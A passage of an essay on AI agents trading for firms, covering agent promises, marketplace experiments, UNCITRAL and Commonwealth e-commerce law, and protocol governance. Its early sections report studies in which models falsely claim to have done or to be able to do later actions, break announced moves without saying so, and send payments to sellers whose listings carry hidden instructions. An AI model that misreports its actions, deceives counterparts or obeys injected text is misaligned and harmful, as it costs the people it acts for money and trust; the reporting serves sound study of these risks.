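An agent may promise something it cannot do. For example, a seller's agent may write, "I'll let you know if the lorry is late," although it runs only when somebody sends it a message. Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Empty Commitments* with 293 requests for reminders, callbacks and other later actions. Four small open models had no tools for acting later, yet in 45.9% of their replies they promised to do so or claimed to have done it already. GPT-6.1 Sol did this in 4.4% of its replies, though it also judged the results.

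The automatic checker flagged some replies that people considered harmless. Even if none of these disputed replies counts as a failure, the small models' failure rate is at least 31.5%. Giving these models a scheduling tool reduced that rate to 14.8%. In some of the remaining failures, the model promised a reminder but never used the tool to set it.

Tang and colleagues build on Singh's idea of a commitment by testing whether the agent can carry it out. Their checker compares each promise with the agent's tools before the reply goes out. When they had the models rewrite the flagged replies, the failure rate without tools fell by 42.5 percentage points. A trading protocol could apply this by accepting a delivery promise only if it included the number of an actual booking. The seller would have to run most of the checks, because the buyer cannot see which tools the seller's agent has.

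Agents also break promises they could keep. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had nine leading models announce a move in simple games and then choose privately. The models departed from their announcements in about 56.6% of scenarios, and most models usually did so without acknowledging they were breaking a promise. Some departures were harmless or even benefited the other players. Each game lasted only one round, so a model lost no future business by breaking its word, whereas a seller with regular customers has more to lose. Still, the result is a good reason not to treat an agent's assurance as security for a payment. A log of commitments would at least show that the seller had broken its word.

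### Well-formed offers, badly chosen

Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace is a useful test of what structured messages can achieve, because its agents already used them. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, all represented by agents. The agents could chat freely, but a business made an offer in a separate type of message that listed items, quantities and prices. To accept, the customer's agent sent a payment that named the offer, so anyone reading the record could tell whether a sale had taken place.

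The agents nevertheless chose badly. They accepted the first offer in 60 to 100% of cases and hardly ever the third, which gave fast businesses a 10- to 30-fold advantage over slower ones. When the number of search results rose from 3 to 100, the customers' total benefit fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. These models are now more than a year old, and GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so current agents may do better.

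A bidding deadline like the one in FIPA's contract net would be a partial remedy, because a seller would gain nothing by answering in one second instead of ten. It would help agents that never wait for a second offer, but not an agent that collects five offers and still prefers the one it read first.

A protocol has even less control over how well an agent bargains. In simulated consumer sales, *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) found that buyers' agents often overpaid after revealing their budget to a seller's agent that asked for it early in the conversation. When budgets were high, the newest GPT models tested and the DeepSeek models avoided overpaying, but the others still overpaid to some degree. A separate message type for offers cannot stop an agent from revealing its budget in the chat.

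Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) shows the same difference in skill with real goods. For one week, Claude agents traded the belongings of 69 employees, who could not intervene. The agents negotiated in ordinary language without a preset protocol and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In parallel simulated markets, Anthropic compared a stronger model with a weaker one. For the same item, the stronger model obtained $2.68 more on average as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. It sold a broken folding bike for $65, while the weaker model got $38. People rated both models' deals as equally fair, so those with the weaker agent apparently didn't notice their disadvantage. Even a perfect record of the $38 bike sale would not reveal it.

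Businesses can deliberately exploit an agent's poor judgement. Bansal and colleagues had some businesses add fake awards, invented reviews, scare stories about competitors or hidden instructions to their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these attempts, but GPT-4o and two smaller open models often sent all their payments to businesses that used hidden instructions. A message standard could expose fake awards by requiring every award to carry a digital signature from the organisation that gave it. Hidden instructions are harder to stop, because they can go into any field that a language model reads as text. A spending limit outside the model's control, like those in AP2, would at least cap the loss.

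### Which exchanges need a structured record?

Free text is enough when agents are exploring. A buyer's agent that wants to know which pump can handle hot, salty water will learn more from a conversation than from a catalogue with fixed fields, and another question is enough to clear up a misunderstanding. Free text is also enough for unusual events, such as a pump that arrives with a cracked housing, for which nobody has designed a form. For stock and price checks that agents repeat thousands of times, an Agora-style format saves money, and the agents can negotiate it themselves because errors are easy to correct.

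Small deals within a group can also work with very little structure. The goods in Project Deal cost about $22 on average, and the owners were colleagues who met to exchange them. The agents still drew up and confirmed each deal before the exchange.

An order for $5,000 worth of pumps from another firm needs a fuller record. It should identify the two firms, the goods, the quantity with its unit, the price and the delivery date, and include an explicit acceptance that refers to those exact terms. A later change or cancellation needs the same treatment, as the delayed correction in UCP shows. If one agent passes the purchase to another, it should also send the spending limit and any need for human approval as fixed fields that software can check, because agents have lost such limits when they rephrased a task.

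The agents can still negotiate in ordinary language before they fill in the record, and most of them probably will. But the conversation and the record can conflict. If the conversation ends with "100 this time, as discussed" and the quantity field contains 1,000, a program will ship 1,000 pumps unless the firms have agreed to stop the order when the two don't match.

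## Which rules reach agents whose operators have no contract?

When two firms' agents deal with each other and the firms have no prior agreement, statutes and the general law of contract normally govern any dispute between the firms, and a court can apply them without either firm's prior consent. About half the world's countries have a law influenced by UNCITRAL's 1996 Model Law or have joined the 2005 Convention, but their rules differ. Platforms, networks and certifiers can act faster than a court, but only against firms that have signed up with them. The bodies that run today's agent protocols cannot compel anyone to follow the protocols.

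### Copied more often than joined

The Model Law has always had far more adoptions than the Convention. The table's 2016 figures come from the ten-year review *The United Nations Convention on the Use of Electronic Communications* by Castellani (2016), a UNCITRAL legal officer, and the 2022 figures come from his slides, *UNCITRAL texts on e-commerce* (2022). The later figures come from UNCITRAL itself.

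| Year | States with a law based on or influenced by the Model Law | Parties to the Convention | States that had copied the Convention's rules into their own law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | More than 65 | 7 | At least 15 jurisdictions, not counting parties |
| 2022 | Over 80 | 16 | Over 20 |
| 2024 | Over 90 | 18 | More than 30 |
| 2026 | 88 | 21 | 34 |

UNCITRAL's 2026 figure for the Model Law is lower than its 2024 figure, and UNCITRAL does not explain why. It calls its list of enactments indicative because the list includes only those its secretariat knows of.

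Of the 34 states that have copied the Convention's rules, only eight have also joined it. The other 26 include Australia and Viet Nam. Another 13 states have joined but are not among the 34, so the rules have some legal force in 47 states, more than twice the number that have joined. Russia's membership is of little use to operators with no prior agreement because, according to UNCITRAL, Russia applies the Convention only when the parties to a contract have agreed that it applies.

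It is harder to tell how many countries have any particular rule, because a country can be on the Model Law list without having adopted every rule in it. The United States is listed because its states passed a uniform act influenced by the Model Law, but that act leaves out the Model Law's attribution rule for automatic systems. A seller that finds the buyer's country on the list can expect a court to accept an electronic order in principle, but would have to read that country's statute to learn who is responsible for what the buyer's agent does.

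### Why governments preferred the model law

A government can adapt a model law to its own legal system and pass it like any other statute. By contrast, a treaty needs formal approval, and the government can change its effect only through the declarations the treaty allows. The Model Law also came first, and about 30 of the countries now on the list had already passed their laws by the time the United Nations adopted the Convention in November 2005. The Convention offered those countries less, since it covers only international business contracts.

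But the treaty form cannot fully explain why so few states joined the 2005 Convention. By 2016, 85 states had adopted the United Nations Sales Convention and 156 belonged to the New York Convention on arbitration, although both treaties were decades older. Castellani gives several reasons why only seven had joined the 2005 Convention. Parliaments have little time for commercial treaties, and few voters have heard of this Convention. Developing countries often lack the lawyers to prepare such reforms, and donors have shown little interest in paying for them.

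Smaller countries also had nobody to follow. Western Europe and North America had traditionally led on such treaties, but European governments were busy with their own regional law and the United States had become cautious about multilateral commitments. The European Union and its members also first had to declare which of them had power over the subject.

The United States recommended a convention in 1998, as Martin recounts in *The UNCITRAL Electronic Contracts Convention*. President Obama sent the finished text to the Senate in February 2016, but ten years later the country, oddly, still isn't a party to it.

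The Convention needed three ratifications to take effect, and for a while it seemed that this might never happen. Honduras was the first to ratify, in June 2010, followed by Singapore three weeks later and the Dominican Republic in August 2012. Lambert, in *The U.N. Convention on Electronic Contracting*, called this a return from the dead and argued that observers had overlooked the treaty's influence in South-East Asia, where the regional association ASEAN was encouraging its members to copy the rules. Later events partly support his argument. Cambodia and Viet Nam have copied the rules, the Philippines has joined the Convention, and Thailand has done both.

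In 2005, Martin feared that businesses would avoid the Convention even where it applied, as many had avoided the Sales Convention. American lawyers often excluded that treaty because they didn't know it, and judges had trouble finding foreign decisions on it. The 2005 Convention has so few parties that there has been little chance to see whether he was right.

A country can get most of the rules' benefit by copying them into domestic law, but not all of it. Suppose a buyer's agent and a foreign seller's agent accept a clause that sends disputes to arbitration. The buyer wins and asks a court in the seller's country to enforce the award under the New York Convention, which refers to a signed agreement or an "exchange of letters or telegrams". A domestic statute may not settle whether the agents' messages meet that treaty's requirement. The 2005 Convention addresses this by letting electronic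 communications satisfy the form requirements of older treaties. Castellani considers this a main reason to join, though he worked for the body promoting the treaty.

### Five ways to reach a stranger's agent

According to UNCITRAL, delegates preparing the 2024 Model Law noted that firms mostly used automated contracting for routine, low-risk deals or under agreed frameworks such as online platforms. The delegates expected AI to extend automated contracting to deals with no agreed framework. At least five types of rule could apply to such deals.

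| Type of rule | Who is bound | Who enforces it | What gap remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform terms | Users who accepted them | The platform, by cancelling deals or closing accounts | Deals made elsewhere, and the rights of outsiders |
| Membership rules of a network | Members, and their customers through further contracts | The network's governing body, by suspending members | Often the sale itself |
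| Certification | Firms that apply for a certificate | The certifier, by withdrawing it | Uncertified agents, and mistakes by certified ones |
| Default rules in statute | Anyone whose contract falls under that law | Courts and arbitrators | Finding the other firm, and the cost of suing it |
| Technical standards | Nobody, unless a contract or law requires them | Software that rejects invalid messages | Who pays for a loss |

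Suppose a French buyer's agent finds a Japanese pump maker's website and orders 1,000 pumps when the buyer wanted 100. The firms have never dealt with each other.

If both sides had used the same trading platform, its terms could decide whose order it was and who bears the loss. UNCITRAL explicitly accepts platform rules on attribution, liability and disclosure. Such rules could, for example, let either side cancel within an hour. But the platform writes the rules and may have its own interest in the outcome, as the exchange did in *Quoine*. Its terms also cannot take away an outsider's rights. If the buyer resold 500 pumps before the platform cancelled the deal, the terms would not bind the new owner, who never accepted them. A draft article in UNCITRAL's proposed single text on electronic commerce states this limit for agreements that change the draft's rules.

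A network can reach more firms than a platform because its members do not have to trade in one place. Peppol is such a network for business documents, but it leaves the sale to the buyer and seller. Payment-card networks come closer to what strangers need. The buyer and the pump maker may have no earlier contract with each other, but each has one with a bank or payment company that follows the card network's rules. Those rules let a customer recover money in some disputes, such as non-delivery. Disputing an order that the buyer's own agent placed with a valid card is much harder, because the seller can show that the payment was authorised.

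Castellani warns that a private network's contracts may not be enough to make an electronic agreement enforceable, especially against a party that has had little or no contact with the network. He suggests naming the Convention in the contracts. Although neither France nor Japan has joined the Convention, it can still apply through the law that governs the contract. If the network's terms validly choose the law of Singapore, which has joined, the Convention's rules on automated contracts and typing errors apply to the two firms.

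Without such a choice, a court has to work out which country's law governs. UNCITRAL (2026) lists both France and Japan as parties to the Sales Convention, so that treaty would probably govern much of the sale. But the treaty excludes questions of validity, so whether a mistake releases the buyer would depend on national law. The buyer's lawyers may need advice on Japanese law before they can estimate their chances of avoiding the extra $45,000.

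A method can be certified as reliable before anything goes wrong. According to Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade*, the Commonwealth's new model law lets a state designate expert bodies, such as trade associations or public authorities, to assess whether a method is reliable. A method that passes is legally presumed reliable. If such a body had approved the way the French buyer's agent signs its orders, the Japanese seller could rely on the signature with more confidence.

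A signature method is much easier to certify than an agent's judgement because it does the same thing each time. An agent may handle 500 test orders correctly and then misread an unusual email, or behave differently after its developer updates the model. A certificate might still be useful if it covered something narrower, such as a purchasing limit that software outside the model enforces.

A statute has the widest reach because it applies even to operators who never agreed to it, but a seller who sues under it still has to find a defendant. Under the 2024 Model Law, an automated system's action is attributed to the person who uses the system, and the agent's message may not identify that person. The seller's simplest protection is to have its software refuse any order that doesn't identify the buying firm. UNCITRAL's draft would allow this because it would not require anyone to accept electronic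 messages.

### One statute for the whole order

A country that followed UNCITRAL closely would have to combine texts from 1996, 2005 and 2024, whose wording sometimes differs on the same point. UNCITRAL (2025) acknowledges these differences may make the law less predictable. The Commonwealth, an association of 56 countries, most of them former British territories, has put the rules into one draft statute, which it adopted in September 2025 to replace a 2002 model law.

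The Commonwealth Secretariat's *The Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade and Guide to Enactment* (2025) deals with automated contracts in five consecutive sections:

| Section | Rule | Effect on the pump order |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | Automated systems may form and perform contracts | The buyer cannot object merely because no person reviewed the order |
| 15 | Terms may be in computer code, and a party may not rely on certain unexpected actions | The buyer may escape if its software ordered 1,000 and the seller should have realised |
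| 16 | An action belongs to the person who uses the system, unless the parties agreed on another procedure | The order belongs to the buyer, even if its agent runs on another company's service |
| 17 | A general proposal on a website is normally an invitation to make offers | The seller's web page does not oblige it to sell |
| 18 | A person may withdraw an input error if the system gave no chance to correct it | The buyer's clerk may undo a typing mistake |

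Section 15 changes UNCITRAL's rule on unexpected actions in one small way that could help buyers. UNCITRAL's rule requires the buyer to show that the seller knew or should have known that the buyer "did not expect" the order, while under section 15 it is enough that the seller should have known that the buyer *could not reasonably* have expected it. A seller that does not know what a particular buyer expected may still realise that no sensible firm would expect its software to offer $12,500 for a $50 pump.

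The Commonwealth text is also broader than the Convention. It covers domestic as well as international contracts, and each country decides which transactions to exclude, so a legislature could extend the rule on typing errors to consumers.

A country that readily adopted an earlier model law will not necessarily pass the text. All Canadian jurisdictions have had a version of the 1996 Model Law since the early 2000s, but Canada has adopted none of UNCITRAL's later model laws, Slaw reports. The Commonwealth Secretariat hopes to help governments with the drafting, which would address one of the obstacles Castellani identified.

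### Who runs the current protocols?

The Linux Foundation, a non-profit organisation that hosts open-source projects, took over A2A from Google in June 2025. In December 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Block helped set up the Agentic AI Foundation within the Linux Foundation, and Anthropic contributed MCP. Moving a protocol to a foundation makes competitors more willing to use it, because no single company owns it, but doesn't give the foundation power over the firms that run agents.

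The maintainers decide what goes into the official specification, but they publish it under an open licence, so anyone may copy and change it. If the Japanese seller's agent reports "completed" before the pumps have left the factory, the buyer can complain that the seller misused A2A, but the Linux Foundation has no contract under which it could fine the seller or order it to deliver.

Other standards bodies are working on agents. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) publishes many of the internet's basic protocols, and people have sent it many drafts on how agents should communicate and identify themselves. Anyone may submit a draft, and publication does not mean the IETF endorses it. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops standards for the web, has community groups on agents. These groups are open to the public and can publish reports, but these are not W3C standards.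 Even a finished standard from either organisation is voluntary.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) started an initiative on AI agent standards in early 2026. NIST is not a regulator and cannot order a private firm to change its agent. But federal agencies and large companies often require suppliers, by contract, to follow NIST's standards. A large buyer could require the same of pump sellers' agents, much as Chrysler made its suppliers use X12.

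The FIDO Alliance, which now has AP2, may be able to go further than the other bodies because it already certifies authentication products. It could test whether a product checks mandates properly and refuse to certify one that ignores a limit of 100 pumps. A seller could still use an uncertified product unless payment companies refused to work with it.

### Identifying agents, reporting incidents and reversing actions

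*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes shared services that would work across platforms and protocols, and compares the need for them to the internet's need for secure connections. The proposals include identifiers that link an agent to a responsible person or firm, systems for reporting incidents, and ways to undo an agent's actions.

Requiring the French buyer's agent to present an identifier that named its company would fill the largest gap in the statutory rules, because the seller would know whom to sue. The identifier would be most useful if it also showed who had checked the name, since one that anyone can register without proof would have the same weakness as the UDDI directory. But verified identifiers cost money and reduce privacy. A firm may not want every seller to know that it is looking for a new supplier, so its agent might reasonably stay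 anonymous while asking about prices and identify the firm only when placing an order.

Incident reports would help people outside the dispute. Hardly any EDI disputes reached the courts, so other firms had few public cases to learn from. If 40 buyers reported that the same purchasing agent had added a zero to their orders, its developer could look for the fault and sellers could start asking for confirmation. But a firm has little reason to publicise its own expensive mistake, especially if the report might help the other side in court. A reporting system would need a body that firms trust to receive the reports, and either a legal duty to report or some protection for those who do.

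Reversing an order is the most direct remedy and the hardest to provide. A seller can easily cancel an order for 900 pumps that are still in its warehouse. Once the pumps have shipped, somebody has to pay to send them back, and once the buyer has resold them, reversal may harm a third party. A short delay before an order becomes final would avoid much of this trouble, but it would be unpopular in markets where prices change by the second, and it would not help if nobody at the buyer's firm looked at the order during the delay.

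### Is it too early to fix the rules?

The best argument for waiting is that agents and their protocols are changing quickly. A statute that had prescribed MCP's sessions or the original address of A2A's agent card would already be out of date. Another danger is that the market never develops, as happened after FIPA completed its detailed standard.

Under UNCITRAL's 1996 Model Law, a recipient can delay receipt of an unwelcome message by not opening it, if the message went to an address the recipient had not designated. The 2005 Convention closed this loophole by counting the message as received once the recipient can retrieve it and knows it was sent to that address. But by UNCITRAL's records, 49 of the 88 states on the Model Law list have neither copied the newer rules nor joined the Convention. Some may have corrected the problem in their own way, but many have probably kept the old rule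 because they acted early and never returned to the subject.

Supporters of early rules can reply that waiting also has drawbacks, because legal standards take long to prepare. UNCITRAL began exploring the legal issues of AI and smart contracts in 2018 and adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024. The Convention took 15 years from the American proposal to its entry into force. If governments start only when the technology has settled, firms may spend a decade without clear rules on who is responsible for their agents' actions.

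An early rule can also last if it doesn't depend on a particular technology. The 1996 term "data message" still covers what a language-model agent sends. UNCITRAL reports that the definition was revised only slightly in 2024, to remove outdated technologies. The reply is therefore convincing for basic legal questions, such as whose order it was and whether a seller may profit from an obvious mistake. It is much weaker for message formats, which engineers can change in months without a legislature.

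One way to limit the risk is to start with a form that is easy to change. The lawyer John Gregory, whom Martin quotes, recalled that UNCITRAL chose a model law in 1996 because people were "tentative about its solutions". He thought experience had since shown that the solutions worked and that they deserved the greater force of a treaty. Most governments have been content with the model law.

Regular review would be another safeguard. The Convention's drafters proposed periodic conferences at which member states would examine how courts were applying the treaty and whether it needed changes, but UNCITRAL removed the proposal from the final text. The members therefore have no scheduled review at which to consider whether a rule protecting a "natural person" who mistypes an order should also cover that person's AI agent.
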